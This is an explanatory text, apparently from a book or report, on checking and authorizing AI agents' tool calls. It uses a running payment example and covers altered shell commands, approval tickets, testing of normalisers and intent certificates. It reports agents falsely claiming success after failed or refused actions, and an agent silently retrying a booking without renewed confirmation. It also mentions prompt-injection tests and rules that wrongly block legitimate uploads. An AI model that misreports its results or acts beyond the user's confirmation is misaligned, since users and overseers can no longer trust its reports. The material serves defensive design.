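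The verifier gave the expected answer in 8 of 13 cases. After Zhou added the five missing comparisons, it gave the expected answer in all 13 with the same receipts. Only someone with the signing key could have made these receipts, so the defect would more likely have hidden a bug than helped an outsider. The correction did not resolve the case of the joined arguments, where the receipt and the log match but both contain the same ambiguous record.

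A correct decision also has to reach the agent. In eight tests with the real Claude Code and Codex programs, every permitted action ran and no denied action did. While setting up the tests, Zhou found that a logging program held back CATP's answer until CATP had finished. By then Codex was no longer reading, so it missed the denial. An agent program should treat a missing answer as a denial.

CATP's receipts show what the key holder recorded before the tool ran, but not whether the tool then carried out the recorded action. That depends on all the software between the permission and the result.

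### Commands that change on the way

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often that software changes a call, looking mainly at shell commands from ordinary development work. No attacker was involved, and every change they found came from normal software mishandling a command.

They call the property they tested *intent-execution correspondence*. It holds when the executed action matches the one the model's call specifies. "Intent" here means the call as the model wrote it, so the property can hold even if the model misunderstood the user.

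A command passes through five hops, and software can alter it at each one.

| Hop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tool serialization | The *harness*, the program that runs the agent, turns the call's arguments into text |
| Host wrapper | The harness wraps the text in a command of its own and starts a shell |
| Shell parse | The shell interprets the text |
| Process interface | The shell and operating system pass the arguments to the requested program |
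| Target parser | The program interprets its arguments |

Let *a* be the intended action and *rᵢ* the action that the receiver at hop *i* understands. The first hop that changed the call is then

*min { i : rᵢ ≠ a }*.

This position matters because a change at one hop can hide another change further along. It also determines the repair.

A hop may remove quotation marks, so that `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. It may also replace text that the model meant literally, split one argument into two, or cut the command short. Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell for Windows, cuts a quoted argument after 8,186 characters, and the older Windows shell cmd.exe ends a command at the first line break.

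### Observing a command without running it

Yang and colleagues had records of real commands but couldn't safely rerun them, since some would have changed files. So they started each command exactly as the harness would, but replaced the program that would have executed it with a *witness*, which only reports what it received.

For Bash, the evidence came from a start-up file that the shell reads before it runs a command. For PowerShell, Microsoft's newer shell, the shell's own parser read the script without executing it. For an ordinary program, a small substitute ran in its place and recorded the arguments it would have received.

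They then used the receiver's parser to decide whether the action had changed. Comparing the text character by character would have been misleading, because a shell often accepts several ways of writing the same argument. In one sample, text comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 unchanged pairs. As with the spelling of values, whether two calls are the same depends on how the receiver interprets them.

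### How often commands changed

The main data set contained 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows over 11 weeks while working for six developers at one company. About a quarter of the calls were "exposed", meaning they contained something a hop might alter, such as code, backslashes or long text.

| Tool | Exposed calls | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Bash tool | 7,491 | 902 (12.0%) |
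| PowerShell, both agents | 4,491 | 297 (6.6%) |
| Total | 11,982 | 1,199 (10.0%) |

The 12.0% figure is therefore a share of the exposed calls. About 2.5% of all recorded calls changed, which is still a lot for software that is supposed to pass a command on unaltered. Some kinds of call changed much more often. In the Bash tool, 67% of the exposed calls with a pair of backslashes changed, as did every call of 8,000 characters or more.

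Of the 663 calls that ran with altered backslashes, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action without an error. Backslashes occur in Windows paths and search patterns, so losing one can make a command search for different text or miss a file. By contrast, all 11 commands that ran after a hop had cut them short failed with an error.

A policy engine that had checked the original text would have made a sound decision about a command that never ran. Yang and colleagues' figures show how unreliable the path can be, but they did not measure how often a changed command would have broken a permission rule.

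The problem also depends heavily on the platform. On Linux, commands that a harness passed directly to the shell as an argument always arrived intact, including in one set of 161,214 Codex calls. Commands on Linux did change when a harness handled them first, for example by typing them into an interactive terminal. All ten harnesses in the study changed a call in at least one setup, so a company can't avoid the problem just by choosing a different agent.

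This problem also affects tools other than shells. An MCP server for fetching web pages changed a backslash in a URL to a forward slash and reported success. A rule about URLs would have checked the address the model wrote, but the server requested a different one.

### How agents react to a changed command

When a changed command does cause an error, the error message makes it look as if the agent wrote invalid text. In 306 of the 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, the agent had written valid text and a hop had changed it. The agent recovered from 162 of these 306 failures by trying again, gave up on 30 after retrying, and never retried the other 114.

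In one experiment, 13 models had to commit a code change with a message that contained quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the launch method altered it. Only 1 of 39 runs ended with the intended message in place, and in 19 runs the agent reported success after failing.

This has to be fixed in the harness, because giving the agent better information didn't solve it. When Yang and colleagues showed two models the command as sent, the command as received, and the hop that changed it, the models did not perform significantly better on a set of multi-step tasks.

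These failures matter for authorization because the agent often responds by rewriting a command that was correct. The rewritten command is a new call, and the earlier permission doesn't cover it.

### INTACT's repair

INTACT, the repair that Yang and colleagues built, takes the command before it reaches the host wrapper. It sends the command by a path that the faulty hop doesn't parse, because adding more quotation marks would only move the problem to the next parser. It may put the command in a file for the shell to read, or encode it so that the wrapper passes it on unchanged. If no such path exists, INTACT rejects the command and reports why.

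Some launch methods change a command at two hops, and both need repair. In one PowerShell setup, repairing only the wrapper fixed 31 of 69 failures, repairing only the process interface fixed none, and repairing both fixed all 69.

Yang and colleagues tested INTACT on tasks built from changes they had seen in real use. They replayed the agent's recorded actions from 173 failures that involved a changed call, this time with the faulty hops repaired, and the task succeeded in 137 cases (79.2%). As a control, they also replayed 187 failures without a changed call, and none succeeded. This is good evidence that INTACT fixes the path rather than just making the tasks easier.

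Only two of the 36 remaining failures involved something INTACT couldn't carry, so the 79.2% is not the share of commands it delivers correctly. Another 22 failures came from an action that no hop had changed, and in the other 12 the agent had already given up after a misleading error. In the developers' daily work, the version for Claude Code caught all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed and added a median of 4 milliseconds per rerouted call.

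INTACT also rewrites the command, and the rewritten version may only tell the shell to read a certain file. Checking that version would give the policy engine almost no information, so Yang and colleagues require the harness to apply its permission rules to the original command. The file needs protection too, because if the agent or another program edited it after the check, the shell would run something the engine hadn't approved.

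### Digests of approved calls

To detect such an edit, the normaliser can compute a digest of the call when the engine approves it, and the executor can compute it again just before acting. IntentFlow does this before it runs a tool. If the digests differ, the executor refuses the call.

The digest should cover everything that affects the result, including the tool, the principal, the source account and any defaults the normaliser filled in. Both sides also have to arrange the data identically. CATP sorts the field names first, so that two programs that store the same fields in a different order get the same digest. It also adds a fixed label for the kind of record, so that nobody can pass off a policy's digest as an action's digest.

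A matching digest proves that the call hasn't changed, but the circumstances may have. A link in a path may now lead to another file, and an invoice that was unpaid at the check may have been paid since. An approved call sent twice has a matching digest both times, so a digest alone doesn't prevent a double payment.

### Prepare-and-commit tickets

Zhu and Wang's protocol for agents that use several interfaces handles these cases by authorizing each action in two stages. In the *prepare* stage, the system normalises the action into its ten-field effect, checks it against the policy, reads the current state of whatever the action will change, and issues a *ticket*. In the *commit* stage, the agent presents the ticket with the action, and the system checks both before the executor acts.

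The ticket fixes several things. The *grant* in the table is the record of what the user has authorized, with start and expiry times.

| The ticket fixes | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| The route and the executor | Using an approval for one interface on another |
| A digest of the effect | A different amount, recipient or resource |
| A digest of the grant | A grant that someone has altered or replaced |
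| A snapshot of the current state | A target that has changed since the check |
| A digest of the earlier actions | A new combination, such as reading a secret and then sending a message |
| A key for the user's request | Carrying out the same request twice |

At commit, the system ignores its earlier interpretation and normalises the action again from the beginning. Let *r*, *e*, *g* and *W* be the route, effect, grant and state at the prepare stage, and let a prime mark their values at commit. The action can go ahead only if

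*r′ = r*, *H(e′) = H(e)*, *H(g′) = H(g)* and *W′ = W*.

The earlier actions must also match, the grant must still be in force, and the ticket and request key must both be unused. The system evaluates the policy again, so any rule tightened since the first check applies. It computes the grant's digest from the grant itself, because a digest supplied with the request could belong to an older version.

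The system binds each ticket to a route because even routes that seem to have the same effect may handle a call differently. A command-line program may fill in different defaults from a web form, or interpret a value differently. If an agent prepares a payment on one route and presents the ticket on another, the system cancels the ticket and requires a new one. The policy decision may well be the same, but the system will have checked the action on the route that will carry it out.

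The last comparison and the action have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise the state could still change between them, and the ticket would only shorten the time in which that can happen.

The protocol also distinguishes a refusal from an unknown result. If a check fails before the executor acts, the result is "Deny". If the executor may have acted but no valid receipt arrives, the result is "Indeterminate". Because a lost reply doesn't show that the action failed, the system has to find out what happened before anyone tries again.

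Zhu and Wang tested the commit stage with 168 probes, applying 14 kinds of fault to each of their 12 kinds of effect. All 168 gave the intended result. In 132, the system refused the action before it had any effect. Another 24 tried to repeat an action that had already happened, and none succeeded. In the last 12, the receipt went missing, and the system reported "Indeterminate".

The tickets also address most of the 292 scenarios that a shared policy alone got wrong in the larger test. Of these, 96 involved a changed route, 96 involved a changed state, and 100 combined actions that were acceptable separately. The tests ran in a simulated environment whose executors supported the protocol, so they don't show that an existing bank or email service can compare the state and act in one step.

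### A retry needs its own authorization

A user's confirmation can also become outdated. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into fixed checks on tool calls. One of its rules requires the user to confirm any change to a booking, and each attempt to make a change, even a failed one, uses up the confirmation.

NOMOS applied the rule in a test with a simulated airline customer. The customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the call because some data had the wrong format. The agent tried again without telling the customer. NOMOS blocked the second call because the confirmation covered only the first. The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a human.

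Yu and colleagues treat a silent retry as a separate authorization event, because an agent that keeps adjusting a failed call can end up far from what the user approved. Evidence from shell commands supports this: after a command was changed, agents often rewrote commands that had been correct. In the airline case, the retry could succeed only if it differed from the first attempt, and the customer hadn't seen the difference.

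The rule can also block actions the customer wants. Here, the agent gave up instead of asking for a second confirmation, so it didn't make the booking the customer wanted. When Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations through their rules, the rules refused five of the six calls to the worst-affected tool in runs that had ended well, mainly because earlier attempts had used up the confirmation.

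A less strict rule would be safe when the system knows that the first attempt had no effect and the second call has the same digest, because the user would only be confirming the same thing again. If any authority-bearing argument has changed, the agent should show the user the new values. If nobody knows whether the first attempt succeeded, even an identical call has to wait.

### Maria's payment from approval to transfer

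Maria's company can combine these methods in its payment gateway. Its bank is a separate organisation, so the gateway can't update the company's records and move the money in one indivisible step. It has to reserve the invoice first:

1. The gateway parses the call once, and rejects it if it contains a repeated or unknown field.
2. The normaliser builds the record for invoice 3071, with OP-01 as the source account.
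3. The engine permits the payment. The gateway writes the decision to its log and creates a ticket, which includes the fact that the invoice is unpaid.
4. Just before payment, the normaliser builds the record again from current data, and the gateway compares it with the ticket.
5. If everything matches, the gateway uses up the ticket and marks the invoice "payment in progress" in a single database transaction.
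6. It sends the bank the account numbers, the amount and the request key, all taken from the checked record.
7. It compares the bank's confirmation with the record and marks the invoice as paid.

The seventh step can't prevent a wrong payment, but it can reveal one while there may still be time to recall the money.

Several things could happen between the approval in step 3 and the comparison in step 4.

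| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone changes Northgate's bank account in the supplier register | The new record has a different payee account, so the gateway refuses the payment |
| A colleague pays invoice 3071 by hand | The invoice is no longer unpaid, so the state doesn't match |
| The company withdraws Maria's right to pay from OP-01 | The policy check fails |
| The agent switches to the bank's website | The gateway cancels the ticket, and the new route needs its own |

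The first event may be legitimate, for example if Northgate has changed banks and a staff member has verified the new account. The gateway still refuses the old ticket, so the agent has to prepare the payment again. This takes a few seconds, and the engine then checks the account that will receive the money.

Suppose everything matches, but the bank rejects the payment because the memo is too long. The bank has confirmed that no money moved, so the gateway can release the invoice. The agent shortens the memo and submits a new call, which gets a new digest and a new ticket. The company could allow the new call without asking Maria, since none of its rules depend on the memo. If the agent also changes the amount, the gateway should refuse the call, because the new amount doesn't match the registered invoice.

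A timeout is more dangerous. The gateway sends the payment, but the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. The agent may well try again, and its second call would be correct in every detail. But invoice 3071 is still marked "payment in progress", so the gateway refuses the call and queries the bank for the status of the original request key. If the bank reports that it has made the payment, the gateway marks the invoice as paid. If the bank has no record of the key and confirms that it won't process the request later, the gateway releases the invoice and the agent can prepare a new payment. If the bank can't give an answer, the invoice stays locked until a person finds out whether the payment was made.

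## Testing a normaliser and the cost of refusing unclear requests

Just before paying, Maria's gateway rebuilds the record and compares it with the first. This reveals any changes since the approval, but not a bug in the normaliser, which would put the same error in both records. The company has to find such bugs by testing.

Developers usually start by testing examples, such as checking that "1,240.00" becomes 124,000 cents. These tests are useful, but they cover only the cases the developer thought of.

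### Property tests

In *property-based testing*, the developer states a rule that must hold for a whole class of inputs. A program called a *generator* then produces many random inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. Useful rules for a payment normaliser include:

- Two spellings of the same supplier, account or sum give the same record.
- Two different suppliers, accounts or sums never give the same record.
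- Normalising a value that is already in canonical form changes nothing.
- Nothing the model writes changes the principal, the tenant or the role.
- If an authority-bearing argument is missing, the normaliser fills in the company's default or refuses the call.

For the first rule, the generator can pick a supplier from a test register and vary the spelling of its name, for example by adding spaces or writing an accented letter as two characters. The right answer is the supplier the generator picked.

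Testing the second rule requires pairs that are almost the same, since two suppliers chosen at random rarely have similar names. The generator could change one digit of an account number, or replace "Ltd." with "GmbH". For commands, it could split one argument into two. That kind of test would have shown that the adapter Zhou examined gave different argument lists the same record.

A poor generator can make a weak test look thorough. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, describe one that returns 0 half of the time and otherwise adds 1 to another number produced in the same way. The probability of the number *n* is

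*1 / 2ⁿ⁺¹*.

This generator can produce every whole number, but it exceeds 30 only about once in two billion attempts. If it supplied amounts in cents, it would almost never test a payment near Maria's limit of 200,000. Ng and colleagues built a library, Basalt, in which developers can prove that a generator produces a certain feature with at least a given probability. They have used it to write generators for Cedar. A smaller team could have its generator choose many amounts just below and just above the limit, and count how often each kind of case occurs.

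Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report a similar difficulty in *How We Built Cedar*. If a generator creates policies, data and requests independently, the policies mostly refer to things that don't exist, so the tests mainly exercise error-handling code. The Cedar developers therefore generate a description of the data first, then matching data, then policies and requests that use it. They also run a second generator whose output contains more mistakes, because tests from the first rarely reach the error-handling code.

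A generator for Maria's normaliser could likewise invent a company with accounts, suppliers and invoices, and then write calls that refer to them.

The Cedar developers also use round-trip tests, which write a policy out as text, parse the text and check that the result matches the original. These tests found 8 of the 21 bugs that random testing uncovered in Cedar. The payment gateway needs the same test because it writes the checked record out as text for the payment tool to read.

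### Differential tests

Property tests depend on the team's idea of which spellings are equivalent, and the executor may interpret those spellings differently. A *differential test* gives the same input to two programs and compares the results. For a normaliser, the second program should be the executor, running in a test environment where it can't do harm. The test sends a call to both, then compares the account and sum in the normaliser's record with those the tool used.

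Cedar's developers compare their production code with a simpler model of it, written in the proof language Lean. They run each test for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs. One test revealed a bug in a third-party package for parsing IP addresses, the numeric addresses of computers on a network, which the developers eventually replaced with their own parser. A normaliser that filters addresses could easily rely on a package like that, and few developers would think to test it.

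Disselkoen and colleagues have no Lean model of Cedar's parser, partly because it was unclear what they could prove about one. A normaliser is largely a parser, so its developers will probably have to rely on tests too.

Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence if they share code. If the normaliser and the payment tool use the same library to read dates, they will make the same mistakes. A test environment can also differ from the real one in its settings or version. The team should save every input that has caused a disagreement and rerun them all whenever the tool changes.

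### Mutation tests

A *mutation test* introduces one deliberate fault and checks whether anything catches it. The fault can go into a request, to test the normaliser, or into the normaliser's own code, to test the test suite.

Zhu and Wang put faults into the requests for their cross-interface protocol. For each of the 60 routes, they left out each of the ten effect fields in turn, which gave 600 faulty requests. Another 60 named the wrong handler, command, endpoint, script or tool, and 60 more had the wrong kind of action. The normalisers rejected all 720 before any reached an executor.

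The researchers put a second set of 24 faults in the *profile*, the fixed list of effects, routes and executors that the protocol covers. They removed routes or normalisers, connected routes to the wrong executor, altered identifiers and added paths around the policy check. To find such a path, the protocol represents the routes as a graph and deletes the policy check from it. If an entry point can still reach its executor, the check can be bypassed. The protocol rejected all 24 faulty profiles.

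Because the profile is finite, Zhu and Wang could test every combination of route and fault type they had chosen. Their results are therefore exact counts, but only for those faults. The 720 requests show that the normalisers detect a missing field or a mislabelled action. They don't show that the values are right, since a normaliser that recorded every source account as OP-01 would still have rejected all 720. The 24 profiles show that the protocol detects inconsistencies in its list of routes, but it can't detect a route missing from the list.

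Zhu and Wang also ran their 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the surrounding software, one that called the authorization code directly and one that sent it messages through a queue. Both versions made the same decision in every scenario, so the queue did not change the results. But both used the same normalisers, so a mistake in a normaliser would have appeared in both.

Maria's company should also deliberately add faults to its normaliser's code, especially ones that produce a complete but wrong record. A developer could make the normaliser read a comma as a decimal point, drop the currency, search every tenant's accounts or take the user's role from the model's arguments. If all the tests still pass after such a change, the test suite has a gap.

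### A rule that is exact

For a very small set of messages, a team can prove that a check is correct instead of sampling inputs. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, did this for an agent that uploads a short status report. Their rule works as follows:

1. The request must contain an endpoint, a path and a body, and nothing else.
2. The endpoint and path must equal two fixed values.
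3. The rule converts every kind of line break in the body to one form, including a backslash and an "n" typed as ordinary characters.
4. The body must then read "status=ok", either alone or followed by an encoded copy of one fixed public text. Line breaks inside the encoded copy don't matter.

They prove that the rule accepts every message of this form and no others. They call it "exact for one finite public message language" but say it is not semantic authorization. The rule can't determine whether a report in different words would be acceptable.

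An earlier version of the rule compared the body with four exact strings. It refused both legitimate uploads in the test because the agent had written the line break as a backslash and an "n", as it appeared in the project's instructions. With the normalised rule, both uploads succeeded. Two uploads of one report are very little evidence, and Singh and Srinivasa wrote the new rule after seeing the old one fail. Still, the case shows that a strict policy can appear to block useful work when the fault is a missed match in the normaliser.

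The company could write an exact rule for its payment memos that accepts only the word "Invoice" followed by the number in the accounts system, but it couldn't write one for everything Maria might ask.

### Intent certificates

A normaliser that refused every call would reject all 720 of the faulty requests above, so a team also has to count the legitimate calls its normaliser refuses. In a separate study, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of error.

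Their system turns the user's message into an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of what the request permits. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action, such as reading or deleting, and limits the resources and effects. It also contains a confidence score, an expiry time and a minimum level of review, which the system's other controls can raise. A model may draft the certificate, but only from the user's own message and trusted data about the request, never from documents or tool results.

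The certificate works together with a *static policy*, the standing rules about what the agent's credentials allow. A call can go ahead only if

*Static(call)* and *Valid(certificate)* and *Consistent(certificate, call)*.

If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the system hides the export tool from the agent, even though the static policy permits exports. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the system refuses a call for 2350 because it is inconsistent with the request.

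Because all three conditions must hold, a certificate can only narrow the static policy, just as a model's judgement can only tighten a policy in Sapien. But a certificate that is too broad can still permit more than the user asked for, so keeping the agent within the request depends on an accurate certificate and a correct estimate of what each call will do.

#### The tests

Zhu and Wang ran the certificates on OpenPort, a gateway for agents that they had helped design. OpenPort already turns many changes into drafts that a person must approve. They used several sets of synthetic tasks:

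| Test | Size | Who wrote the certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the policy logic | 12 tasks | The researchers |
| Main test without a model | 176 tasks: 102 harmless, 74 attacks or ambiguous requests | The researchers; fixed code in two further versions |
| Tasks modelled on four known benchmarks | 25 tasks | The researchers |
| Reading requests | 55 tasks for each of three models | The models |
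| Full system | 34 tasks, three models, three repeats: 306 trials | The models |
| Full system on benchmark-style tasks | 12 tasks, three models: 36 trials | The models |

In the main test without a model, OpenPort alone either showed the agent a dangerous tool it didn't need or accepted an improper call in all 74 attacks and ambiguous requests. With the researchers' certificates, neither happened. No unsafe action ran with or without the certificates, so they reduced what the agent could attempt but did not reduce harm.

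These certificates were correct by design, much like the contracts in the IntentFlow tests. The models, however, identified the kind of action correctly in 73 to 85% of requests, and the limits on resources in only 18 to 58%. A model may therefore correctly identify Maria's request as a payment but still get the account wrong.

#### Unsafe drafts and useful drafts

The 306 trials of the full system consisted of 198 attacks or ambiguous requests and 108 harmless ones. Zhu and Wang report two main measures:

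- *Unsafe accepted authority* is the share of the 198 trials in which the system accepted a call that was inconsistent with the request. An accepted call counts whether it ran or only became a draft, a confirmation request or a *preflight* (a calculation of what a change would affect).
- The *governed artifact rate* is the share of the 108 harmless trials that ended either in a completed task or in something a person could review and approve, such as a draft.

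The system accepted 40 inconsistent calls, so unsafe accepted authority was 0.2020. All 40 remained drafts, and none ran. In 24, the call would have created a record with a larger amount than the user had asked for, and 15 of those had certificates with no enforceable limits. In the other 16, misleading tool descriptions led the model to propose a new record, which a loose certificate allowed.

None of the 108 harmless tasks finished without review. The agent produced a correct draft in 36 of them, a governed artifact rate of 0.3333. In 67, it wrote a malformed call, often for an update, a deletion or an export. Better error messages and a second attempt might have fixed some of these calls. Excessive caution explains little of the overall result, since only four harmless trials ended with a question to the user.

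#### Normalising the certificates

The models used different names for the same limit, such as "limit" and "itemLimit". Zhu and Wang converted these aliases to one canonical name, applied stricter checks to the limits, and worked out what the system would have decided in each recorded trial.

| Certificates | Unsafe accepted authority | Governed artifact rate |
|---|---|---|
| As the models wrote them | 40 of 198 (0.2020) | 36 of 108 (0.3333) |
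| With validated bounds | 15 of 198 (0.0758) | 15 of 108 (0.1389) |
| With validated bounds and a normalised gate | 0 of 198 (0) | 15 of 108 (0.1389) |

Validating the bounds removed 25 unsafe drafts but also 21 useful ones. The normalised gate, which applies the canonical limits when it checks the call, removed the other 15 unsafe drafts without removing any additional useful ones. Forcing a stricter review of risky calls changed nothing on its own, because the unsafe calls were already drafts.

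These figures are promising, but they come from a recalculation without new model runs. Agents therefore had no chance to correct refused calls, and some of the 21 useful drafts might have survived if the models had been run again. The researchers also wrote the new rules after studying the 40 failures, so the rules may work less well on new ones. Because they changed the field names and tightened the checks together, the results don't show how much the aliases alone contributed.

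Zhu and Wang didn't run the same models on OpenPort without certificates, so OpenPort's drafts may be why there were no unsafe executions. They also wrote both the tasks and the correct answers. In the smaller test with benchmark-style tasks, the system stopped all six prompt injections but accepted a draft in all three trials where the call inflated an amount. For a payment agent, the system's handling of exact amounts most needs fixing.

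### What to do with an unclear request

When a normaliser can't determine what a request permits, the application can deny the call, ask the user, prepare a draft for a colleague to review, or let the agent do something narrower, but each option gives somebody extra work.

| Response | Work for the user | Work for reviewers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Notice the refusal and rephrase the request | None, unless the user appeals | The task silently fails |
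| Ask the user | Answer a question each time | None | The user approves out of habit |
| Prepare a draft | Wait for approval | Compare each draft with the original request | Reviewers miss a bad draft among many |
| Take a narrower action | Use a partial result to decide what to do next | None | The action is different, not narrower |

Denial is the safest option if the user finds out about it. In Singh and Srinivasa's test, after each refusal, including the two refusals of legitimate uploads, the agent claimed that it had uploaded the report. The application, not the agent, should therefore tell the user about a refusal. It should also give the agent a specific reason. Zhu and Wang use one code for an unclear request, which the agent should ask the user about, and another for a call that exceeds the request, which the agent shouldn't repeat unchanged.

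Asking the user can save a task that a denial would end. Ameur and colleagues built one version of IntentFlow that blocks a call when it can't resolve a description, and another that asks the user to confirm the call instead. The question has to go to someone who knows the answer, and Maria doesn't when it's about a supplier's new bank account.

A draft takes no action by itself, but it leaves a reviewer to catch any problem. In the full test, the same reviewers would have received 40 unsafe drafts and 36 useful ones. The test contained far more attacks than a normal working day would, but an attacker could also wear reviewers out by producing plausible drafts. Zhu and Wang therefore count an unsafe draft as a failure. Their rule is to deny or question any call that is inconsistent with the request before it becomes a draft, and to reserve drafts for high-risk calls that match it.

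A narrower action is useful when the request has a harmless first part. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, Zhu and Wang's design first issues a certificate for reading only, then a second one for a single deletion after the user approves a record. The first step must use only permissions that the request clearly gives. Paying the smaller of two possible invoices would limit the loss, but Maria still might not have asked for that payment.

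Before the company enforces any of this, it can run the system in what Zhu and Wang call shadow mode, which records the system's decisions but doesn't block anything. The company can then count how many legitimate payments the system would have refused and how many questions each clerk would have had to answer. The old controls have to stay in force until enforcement begins.

Suppose Northgate has two unpaid March invoices in the accounts system, 3071 for €1,240 and 3088 for €310. "The March invoice" could mean either one, so the normaliser refuses the agent's call. The agent may still read both invoices, because Maria is allowed to see them and reading moves no money. The application shows her the two invoice numbers and amounts, taken from the accounts system and not from the model's text, and asks which one she wants to pay. When she chooses 3071, the application stores her answer with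 the invoice number and amount, and the agent submits a new call.
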